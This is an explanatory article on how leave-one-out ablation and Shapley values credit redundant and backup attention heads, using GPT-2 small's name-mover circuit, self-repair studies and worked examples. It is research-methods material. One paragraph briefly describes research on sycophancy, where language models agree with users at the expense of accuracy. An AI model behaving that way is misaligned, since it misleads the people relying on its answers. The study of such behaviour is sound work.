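# How Shapley values and leave-one-out ablation credit redundant and backup components

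## What leave-one-out and Shapley scores measure

Leave-one-out (LOO) scores and Shapley values both measure how much each part of a neural network contributes to the network's performance. A part's LOO score is the drop in performance when only that part is switched off. Its Shapley value is its average effect over many combinations of the other parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a group effort among its participants. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, use both scores to find parts worth studying, and engineers use them to find parts to delete. The two scores agree when parts work independently but can differ when parts interact. The clearest case is redundancy, where one part can stand in for another.

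### Attention heads and ablation

A component, or unit, is any part of a network that a researcher can remove separately, such as a neuron, a convolutional filter in an image classifier, or an attention head in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and each layer adds to those numbers. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens in the text and adds a weighted sum of information from them to the residual stream. McCormick (2025), following a paper from the AI company Anthropic, stresses that heads operate independently, even though standard code combines their matrices. Because each head contributes one term to a sum, a researcher can remove a head by changing that term.

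Ablating a head also affects the rest of the network, because later layers compute from the altered sum. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares ablation with later heads' attention weights allowed to change and ablation with all attention weights fixed at their values from an intact run. The two versions gave similar results in that study. In general, though, when later layers can change in response, the measured damage combines the loss of the head's contribution with the effects of those changes.

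Ablating a head also requires putting something in place of its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also feed the later layers a misleading or incoherent signal, which they call spoofing. To estimate the amount of spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage and compared it with the usual choices on the language model GPT-2 small. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the best constant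 did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation score came from spoofing rather than from missing information.

Replacing a component's output with zero can do more or less damage than other replacements, depending on the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive for language models, because the pruned model had to keep more components to perform well. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means in convolutional networks trained on small images. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral value for a component. Any ablation score, whether LOO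 or Shapley, therefore has a definite meaning only when the researcher specifies the replacement.

### The game and its scores

Once the replacement is chosen, a researcher can treat the network as a cooperative game of the kind Shapley studied. The players are the components, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. A coalition $S$ is the set of components left working when all the others are ablated, and $v(S)$ is the network's performance in that state. Performance can be accuracy, the gap between the network's scores for a right and a wrong answer, or any other measure that gives a single number.

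In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) treat only the 144 attention heads of a multilingual transformer as players. Each head has a gate set to 1 (working) or 0 (removed), so $v(\varnothing)$ describes the network with every head removed and its other parts still running. They subtract that baseline from all the measurements, which makes $v(\varnothing) = 0$. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use the 17,216 filters of an image classifier as players and replace an absent filter's output with its mean. Neither pair retrains the network after a removal, so $v(S)$ measures what the existing weights can do with some components gone, not what a smaller network could have learned.

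The change in $v$ when component $i$ joins a coalition $S$, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, is its marginal contribution to $S$. The LOO score is the marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other components:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The add-one-in score starts from the other end, with everything ablated, and restores one component:

$$\text{AOI}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

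The Shapley value takes in every coalition that lacks $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value gives each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size that exclude $i$. Only one such coalition has size $n-1$, so the LOO score enters the Shapley value with weight $1/n$. The add-one-in score also has weight $1/n$, because only the empty coalition has size 0.

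The same number comes out of a more physical procedure. Ablate everything, put the components in some order, and restore them one by one, noting how much performance changes when $i$ comes back. Then average over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $P_i^\pi$ is the set of components that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. The formulas match because $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orders put the members of $S$, and no other components, ahead of $i$. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

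LOO scores require only one measurement of the intact network and one per component. Exact Shapley values require $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions, which is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ measurements for 144 heads. In practice, researchers estimate them by sampling random orders.

Four axioms single out the Shapley value among all possible ways of assigning scores:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
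- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither get the same score.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two measures, a component's score is the sum of its scores on each.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, Shapley himself needed only three axioms because his version of efficiency also covered null players. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of removal methods for input features, shows that LOO and add-one-in scores meet every axiom except efficiency. The formal case for Shapley over LOO therefore rests on efficiency, which is an obvious requirement when partners are dividing money but a less obvious one for a network, where there is no payment to divide among the heads.

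### Two heads, either of which suffices

Take a network with two heads, A and B, that supply the same piece of information. The network needs it from only one of them. Performance is 0 with neither head and 1 otherwise:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$$

Remove A from the intact network and B still does the job, so A's LOO score is $1 - 1 = 0$. B's is 0 for the same reason. The add-one-in scores are both 1, since either head on its own lifts performance all the way. For the Shapley values there are just two orders to go through:

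| Order of restoring | A's marginal contribution | B's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing) = 1$ | $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) = 0$ |
| B, then A | $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\}) = 0$ | $v(\{B\}) - v(\varnothing) = 1$ |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever head comes first collects all the credit, each comes first half the time, and so they end up with a half each.

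The LOO scores of zero are correct, because removing either A or B alone does not reduce performance. But if someone concludes that these heads do nothing and deletes both, performance falls from 1 to 0. The example is also simpler than real networks, where researchers have found backup heads that only partly replace the heads they back up.

Now suppose that the heads do separate jobs, with A worth 0.6 and B worth 0.4 regardless of what else is running. Then $v(\{A\}) = 0.6$, $v(\{B\}) = 0.4$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. A's LOO score is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ and its add-one-in score is 0.6. Its contribution is 0.6 in both orders, so its Shapley value is also 0.6. All three scores for B are 0.4. Because the heads don't interact, their scores are the same whichever coalition the researcher measures against, and the extra computation that Shapley values require adds no information.

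### Why only one set of scores has to add up

The LOO scores of the heads that do separate jobs sum to 1, the network's full performance, but those of the interchangeable heads sum to 0, although the network performs just as well. The sum can also be too high. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, considers a game in which nothing works unless every player is present. In a network with two heads that works this way, removing either head reduces performance to 0, so each LOO score is 1 and the sum is 2, twice the network's full performance.

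Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. When components are restored one at a time, each one's marginal contribution is the change in performance when it is added. These changes sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ in every order, so their averages over all orders, the Shapley values, do too. A component's LOO score is its marginal contribution when it is restored last. Only one component can be last in a given order, so the LOO scores come from different orders and need not sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

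LOO scores can fail to sum to $v(N)$ because they count value shared between components more than once. In game theory, a coalition's dividend is the value it creates beyond what its smaller sub-coalitions already create. With $v(\varnothing) = 0$, the dividends of all coalitions sum to $v(N)$, as *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) sets out. The interchangeable heads A and B each have a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1 because together the heads are worth 1, not 2. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves, for the input variables of a network, that removing one variable at a time gives every member of a group the full shared dividend, while the Shapley value splits it equally among them. The algebra is the same for heads. A's LOO score is $1 - 1 = 0$ and its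 Shapley value is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. The LOO total for both heads therefore counts the −1 twice. When both heads are necessary, the pair's dividend is +1 and each head's own dividend is 0, so LOO counts the +1 twice, which produces the surplus in the slides.

### Can LOO scores ever be Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that they cannot, "except in the degenerate case". Their proof splits the average over orders into the orders where $i$ comes last and all the rest. Component $i$ comes last in one order out of $n$, and its contribution there is its LOO score, so

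$$\phi_i = (\text{terms from smaller coalitions}) + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{LOO}_i$$

They argue that if $i$ makes a difference to some smaller coalition, the first part is not zero and the Shapley value cannot equal the LOO score. In the degenerate case, no component adds anything to any coalition except the one containing all the others. They expect this almost never to happen in real models.

The decomposition is right and useful, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. The Shapley value equals the LOO score whenever the first part is $(n-1)/n$ of the LOO score, and this can happen when the first part is nonzero. In the example of two heads with separate jobs, head A adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, and its LOO score and Shapley value are both 0.6, since $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The two scores usually differ in the degenerate case, which the conclusion treats as the exception. There the first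 part vanishes and the Shapley value is $\text{LOO}_i / n$, which differs from the LOO score whenever there are at least two components and the LOO score is not zero. The game from the slides, where nothing works unless every component is present, is an example of this case.

Stated correctly, a component's LOO score equals its Shapley value if and only if its contribution when added last equals its average contribution across the earlier positions. Components whose effects simply add up meet this condition, but it would be a coincidence for every component in a large network full of interactions to do so. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's practical point, that LOO scores do not inherit the guarantees of Shapley values, therefore still holds. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) dispute Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's separate theorem about attention flows, on grounds that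 do not bear on LOO.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also describe the redundant case in words. When two representations play the same critical role in a prediction and only one is necessary, LOO gives both a score of zero. Such components fail the corrected condition in a predictable direction, because each contributes something when added early and nothing when added last, and LOO measures only that last contribution.

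## Backup attention heads and what single ablations miss

Real language models contain attention heads that take over when others are ablated, and the best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model handles the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used. For example, after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behavior to a circuit, a set of components that carry out a task together, containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on this measure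 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

### Name movers and their backups

In the circuit, heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Later heads use that signal to steer attention away from "John". Three heads near the end of the network, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average, they place 59% of their attention on that name. Two other heads, called negative name movers, also attend to it but lower its score.

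To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence containing different names, while holding the other heads' outputs fixed. When they then mean-ablated all three name movers at once and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the researchers repeated the search with the name movers removed, a different set of heads had the largest direct effects. They kept the eight that had no other role in the circuit and passed a 2% effect threshold, which they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the wrong one. Removing the name movers also made the negative name movers lower the right name's score by less, and one of them began to raise it.

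### How much the backups do before and after

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same hand-off with zero ablation while developing a method for finding backups. They treated the three name movers as the primaries, and recorded both the logit difference and each group's direct contribution to it, which is the part that comes directly from what the group's heads write into the residual stream.

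| | Intact model | Primaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the 3 primaries | 2.52 | 0 |
| Direct contribution of the 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Direct contribution of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Ablating the primary heads removes their contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference drops by only 0.28. The eight documented backup heads make up 1.11 of the loss and the other 133 heads make up 1.17, so the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The heads' contributions don't sum exactly to the logit difference because other parts of the model contribute too.

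The backups also contribute 0.57 in the intact model, more than a fifth of what the primaries contribute, so both papers' description of them as inactive there is too strong. One backup places 29% of its attention on the right name before the primaries are removed. Its direct contribution is 0.07 before the removal and 0.21 after.

Gong and colleagues then compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together:

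| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single removals combined, and 2.2 times as much as the two group removals combined (0.58). Removing a random set of eleven heads showed no such excess, so the excess is not a general effect of removing many heads.

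In these figures, leave-one-out (LOO) scores miss much of what the primary and backup heads do. The average primary contributes 0.84 directly but has a LOO score of only 0.10. The average backup has a LOO score of about 0.05, and when Gong's team ranked the 141 other heads by how much removing each one alone changed the model's output, none of the eight backups made the top 20. Ablating whole groups is also misleading. Removing the primaries causes a drop of 0.28 and removing the backups causes a drop of 0.30, so the groups look equally unimportant, although the primaries contribute over four times as much in the intact model. Once the primaries are gone, removing the backups causes a drop of 1.02.

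With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half its original value. Evidently, other components can do part of the task, and they cannot be found by testing only the eleven documented heads.

### Where self-repair comes from

When the remaining components compensate for an ablated one, researchers call it self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness. McGrath and colleagues soon weakened that explanation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that later attention layers increased their contributions after an earlier one was ablated, even in models trained without dropout.

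Some of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing a head's contribution can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then magnifies what is left. If the stream shrinks by 10%, each remaining contribution counts for about 11% more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed some self-repair to this effect and concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain the rest.

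In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the score of a word that appears in the text and that earlier layers already favor. One of GPT-2 small's negative name movers is such a head. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", copy suppression heads subtract less from its score, which partly offsets the loss. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), attributed 39% of self-repair to this mechanism in one narrow setting.

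Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, have since put all three sources into one account:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the heads made before they were ablated, and $H$ is the drop in the logit difference after ablation. The gap between them consists of released copy suppression ($R$), the net response of all other heads and layers ($B$), and rescaling ($N$). In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, these three effects offset 0.97 logits of the loss when the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name were ablated. The other heads and layers accounted for 0.51 of that (53%), released copy suppression for 0.32 (33%), and rescaling for 0.14 (14%).

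These shares vary widely between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, for ablated heads that had contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters repaired about 0.55 logits, more than it had lost, and released suppression alone covered 73% of the loss. The model with 12 billion parameters repaired only about 0.12. The same direct contribution would give an ablation score of about −0.05 in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger one. The best-documented case of self-repair is GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, so it may overstate how much ablation scores miss in larger models, at least on this task.

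### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components do not wait for a failure and then switch on, as the word "backup" suggests. They point out that an ordinary ablation cannot settle the matter because it compares only two states. A component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to the missing signal can look the same in both.

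They therefore turned the signal down in steps. In four language models that had to judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons carrying more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set those neurons' signal to a strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$. A unit that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Most units followed a straight line instead:

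$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ compensates by contributing more as the signal weakens. Of 81 units, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted contributions at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

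The formula also shows how a useful unit can have almost no measured effect. If $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. The LOO score measures the unit's contribution only at $\lambda = 1$, where the two terms cancel.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They weakened the three primaries in steps of 25% and measured the average damage from ablating one backup at each step. It rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups in GPT-2 small seem to respond in proportion to how much the primaries are weakened, starting from the first small reduction. Ahmad's team tested the true-or-false units only on components that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of compensating units could differ elsewhere.

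The two papers disagree more about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. When Gong's team held the rescaling factors at their values from the intact model, the backups' ablation effects grew about a fifth less. The tasks and measures differ, but rescaling doesn't explain most of the compensation in either case.

### Duplicates and responding backups

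Two heads can also be duplicates that work at the same time without responding to each other. For example, A and B might each add 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other, in a model that answers correctly whenever the difference is positive. By contrast, a primary head A might add 2 while a backup head B adds nothing until A is removed, and then adds 2.

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
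|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: logit difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Primary and backup: logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either pair: answer correct? | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the researcher measures accuracy, both pairs behave like the two interchangeable heads in the earlier example, and every LOO score is 0. Measuring the logit difference instead gives each duplicate a LOO score of 1, its full contribution, but the primary and the backup still get 0.

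So duplicates mask each other's contributions only when the performance measure levels off, as accuracy does once the answer is right. A backup that responds to the primary's removal masks the primary's contribution in both accuracy and logits. GPT-2 small's excess damage is measured in logits, so duplicates alone cannot explain it, and something in the network must change when the primaries are removed. Gong and colleagues confirmed that the backups' response matters by removing the primaries and then holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

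Real backups combine both kinds of behavior, since they contribute something all along and more after another head is removed. Performance measurements alone also can't show which head is the primary. Swapping A and B leaves the second row of the table unchanged, so any score that satisfies the symmetry axiom, including the Shapley value, must give them equal credit. The primary can be identified by its direct contribution in the intact model.

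### Evidence from other tasks

Outside IOI, there is good evidence that single ablations miss important components, but less evidence about why. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed as much as 63.7% of a model's gain from repetition, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, the two smallest losses.

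This doesn't necessarily contradict the Pythia results, where larger models repaired less. Gupta's team compared models after equal losses of direct contribution, whereas five heads are a smaller part of a larger model. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, and many of them may contribute to the same task. The small loss shows that the model can do without the top five heads, but it doesn't show that other heads responded to their removal.

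Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a larger gap between single and joint ablations in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Each transformer had 20 components: 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward layers. Ye looked at components that ranked much higher by gradient size, a common shortcut for estimating importance, than by ablation. Over ten training runs, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing all such components from a network at once lowered it by 43.8 points.

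Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss for one component. If the components were independent, the joint loss would equal the sum of their separate losses. The paper doesn't give the number of components removed together, but it counts 35 such attention heads over the ten runs, or about 3.5 per network. At 3.1 points each, their separate losses would sum to about 11 points, so the joint loss is roughly four times the sum. Any feed-forward layers in the group would lower the ratio further.

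A fourfold excess is still large, and in two of the runs joint removal reduced accuracy to zero. But not every run showed such an excess. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss only 14, less than two independent components would produce. The selection also exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a component had to rank low on single ablation to enter the group.

Ye concludes that the components compensate for one another. Removing them together does more damage than the separate removals added up, which shows that they are substitutes. But Ye measured the share of sequences sorted entirely correctly, and duplicates that never respond to each other could produce the same pattern on such a measure. Recording the remaining components' outputs after each removal would show whether they change to compensate.

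### A group of heads that only looks redundant

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) calls three attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it "mutually substitutable", but its ablation results suggest otherwise. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by removing pairs of heads. Removing two substitutes together should do more damage than the sum of the separate removals, because each compensates for the loss of the other until both are gone. The one pair reported from this group did only 24% of the summed damage, and two pairs that combined one of the three heads with a head from outside the group did 16% and 28%. The pairs that the paper calls synergistic did 1.4 to 1.7 times the summed damage, which looks more like substitution.

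Neither label is safe, because of how the study measures damage. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. Gong and colleagues show that for small changes this measure grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads don't interact, and removing them changes the logits by $d_1$ and $d_2$. Removing both changes the logits by $d_1 + d_2$, so the ratio of joint to summed damage is approximately

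$$\frac{\|d_1 + d_2\|^2}{\|d_1\|^2 + \|d_2\|^2} = 1 + \frac{2\,\langle d_1, d_2 \rangle}{\|d_1\|^2 + \|d_2\|^2}$$

Here the lengths and the inner product $\langle d_1, d_2 \rangle$ are weighted by the model's output probabilities. The ratio is 2 if the heads have identical effects, 1 if their effects are unrelated, and 0 if they cancel exactly. All six pairs that Jain and colleagues report have ratios between 0.16 and 1.74. Heads that don't interact could produce all of these ratios, so the results don't establish that any of these heads substitute for each other. A logit difference would avoid this problem, because the effects of independent heads on it add.

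## How the Shapley value divides credit among substitutes

Two interchangeable heads each get a Shapley value of 1/2 and a leave-one-out (LOO) score of 0. Substitutes in real networks can come in larger groups, replace each other only partly, or depend on other components, and each of these changes their Shapley values. Unless stated otherwise, performance in the examples below is 0 with every component ablated and 1 with all of them working.

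### Perfect duplicates

Suppose $k$ components supply the same information, and any one of them lifts performance from 0 to 1. Whatever order they are restored in, the first contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0. Each comes first in $1/k$ of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. If $k \ge 2$, every LOO score is 0.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the $k = 2$ case for two AI models that always give the same response and treats the result as a reason against using the Shapley value to detect redundancy.

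Each duplicate's share shrinks as the group grows, although the group's joint effect stays the same. If an independent component adds 0.15 to every coalition, full performance is 1.15. Six duplicates get 0.167 each and still rank above the independent component, but seven get 0.143 each and rank below it. With ten duplicates, each gets only 0.1, so an engineer who deleted the ten lowest-ranked of the eleven components would delete all the duplicates and lose 1. Deleting the independent component and nine duplicates would lose only 0.15. LOO scores rank the duplicates below the independent component once there are two of them, while Shapley values do so only once there are seven.

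In these examples, extra copies add nothing. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) works out a case in which they add a little. The paper proposes a way to train language models that uses Shapley values to divide a reward among several correct answers to the same problem. A group of $m$ identical answers has the value

$$f(m) = \ln(1 + cm)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. By symmetry, each answer's Shapley value is $f(m)/m$, and its LOO score is $f(m) - f(m-1)$. With $c = 1$ and eight answers, the group is worth 2.20, each Shapley value is 0.27 and each LOO score is 0.12.

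The paper also proves that the LOO score in this setting never exceeds the Shapley value. The proof assumes only that each extra copy adds no more than the one before, so it also applies to identical components in a network. The Shapley value is the average of the $m$ increments, and the LOO score is the last and smallest. If the increments grew with each copy, as they do when components depend on each other, the LOO score would exceed the Shapley value.

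### Partial substitutes

If two heads, A and B, are worth 0.8 each alone and 1 together, whichever comes first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes 0.2. Each head therefore has a Shapley value of $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$ and an LOO score of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

The LOO scores sum to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 of the performance without an owner. That 0.6 is the overlap between the heads, $0.8 + 0.8 - 1$. The Shapley value adds half of it to each LOO score, and the same holds for any game with two players and $v(\varnothing) = 0$:

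$$\phi_A = \text{LOO}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) + v(\{B\}) - v(\{A,B\})\bigr]$$

The formula for B adds the same bracketed term to B's LOO score, so the Shapley value can never reverse the LOO ranking of two components when they are the only players. A reversal requires at least three players. For example, with two perfect duplicates and the independent component worth 0.15, LOO ranks the independent component first and the Shapley value ranks it last.

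The shares of 0.5 also don't depend on the 0.8 that each head is worth alone. Two heads that make the same contributions must split the total equally, whether each is worth 0.5 alone (independent heads), 0.8, or 1 (perfect duplicates). Their LOO scores fall from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0 as the overlap grows.

### A primary component and its backup

The Shapley value gives unequal substitutes unequal credit. Suppose the primary component P provides full performance on its own, and the backup B is dormant, contributing nothing while P works. Without P, B restores a fraction $b$ of the performance. Then $v(\{P\}) = v(\{P,B\}) = 1$ and $v(\{B\}) = b$.

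| | P | B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the order P, B | $1$ | $0$ |
| Contribution in the order B, P | $1 - b$ | $b$ |
| Shapley value | $1 - b/2$ | $b/2$ |
| LOO score | $1 - b$ | $0$ |

If a backup B restores 90% of performance when the primary component P is removed, P's LOO score is 0.1 and B's is 0. Their Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. P alone is worth 1, so LOO misses 0.9 of its value, and the Shapley value recovers half of that. But the Shapley value also gives the two components similar credit, although P produces all of the performance in the intact network.

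B's 0.45 comes entirely from the order in which B returns before P. This credits B for work it doesn't do in the intact network, and whether a score should include such work depends on the study's question.

Gong and colleagues use a backup with $b = 1$ in a proof about what measurements of the intact model can reveal. Their example has a primary, a perfect backup and an irrelevant component. The strength of the output signal is

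$$q + (1 - q)\,a$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary works and 0 if it doesn't, and $a$ is the backup's activation. While $q = 1$, the signal is 1 for any value of $a$. The backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation in the intact model, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to each is 0. Any score that uses only these measurements must therefore rate them equally.

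The primary's LOO score is also 0 because the backup replaces it completely, so LOO scores all three components the same. Their Shapley values are 1/2 for the primary, 1/2 for the backup and 0 for the irrelevant component. The Shapley value can separate the backup from the irrelevant component because it includes coalitions without the primary.

### Several backups of different strengths

A primary can have several backups, some better than others. Suppose that P, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.6 alone, and that any coalition performs only as well as its best member. The game then splits into layers. All three components can supply the first 0.6 of performance, only P and B can supply the next 0.3, and only P can supply the last 0.1. Within a layer, the components that can supply it are perfect duplicates and share it equally. By the additivity axiom, each component's Shapley value is the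 sum of its shares:

| Layer | P | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Next 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Last 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| LOO score | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The second backup has lowered P's share from 0.55 to 0.45, even though it can't do anything that B can't do better.

*MinShap* (2026), a paper on choosing input variables for statistical models, gives an example with the same structure. Three variables form a chain in which each variable after the first equals the previous one plus fresh noise, and the outcome equals the last variable plus noise. Alone, the variables explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and a set of them explains as much as its best member. Dividing the layers gives Shapley values of 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, while the LOO scores are 0, 0 and 1. The first two variables add nothing once the third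 is available, but their Shapley values add up to 7/6 units out of the total of 3.

*MinShap* notes that a variable with a Shapley value of 0 must also add nothing to the full set. This is true of explained variance, which extra variables never reduce. It can fail in networks, where restoring a component sometimes makes performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of neurons that harm performance unless both are present or both are absent. Suppose performance is 1 with both neurons or neither, and 0.6 with only one. Restoring the first neuron then changes performance by −0.4, and restoring the second changes it by +0.4. Averaged over both orders, each neuron's Shapley value is 0, although its LOO score is 0.4.

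### Name movers and backups in GPT-2 small

We can calculate Shapley values for the primary and backup heads in GPT-2 small from real measurements. The group ablations by Gong and colleagues cover every state of a two-player game. The three name movers are one player, the eight documented backups are the other, and the rest of the model always stays intact.

| Groups working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
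| Neither | 1.27 |
| Name movers only | 2.27 |
| Backups only | 2.29 |
| Both | 2.57 |

The name movers add $2.27 - 1.27 = 1.00$ if they return first and $2.57 - 2.29 = 0.28$ if they return second. The backups add 1.02 if they return first and 0.30 if they return second.

| | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Added when restored first | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Added when restored second (LOO) | 0.28 | 0.30 |
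| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The Shapley values sum to 1.30, the total loss from removing both groups, whereas the LOO scores sum to 0.58. The difference of 0.72 is the overlap between the groups, and each group's Shapley value includes half of it.

The order of the two groups means little, because the logit difference varied by about 0.1 (one standard deviation) between sets of prompts, five times the gap between 0.64 and 0.66. The groups receive nearly equal credit even though the name movers' direct contribution in the intact model is more than four times the backups'. This is because the Shapley value depends only on the four performance figures, and swapping the two groups would barely change those figures.

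These results fit the case of partial substitutes better than that of a primary with a dormant backup. As fractions of the 1.30 total, the name movers alone provide 0.77 and the backups alone provide 0.78, close to the 0.8 for heads A and B. If the backups were dormant in the sense used above, removing them from the intact model would have no effect, but it reduces the 1.30 total by 0.30.

The values of 0.64 and 0.66 are for whole groups. Computing a Shapley value for each of the eleven heads, with the rest of the model always working, would require measuring the logit difference for all $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations. The heads' values need not add up to the group values. For example, suppose that one primary component and two backups are perfect duplicates. The backups get 1/2 of the credit in total if they count as one player, but 2/3 if they count as two, because each of the three components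 then gets 1/3. A researcher can therefore change how much credit a function receives by choosing whether to score its components together or separately.

### When copies gain and when they lose

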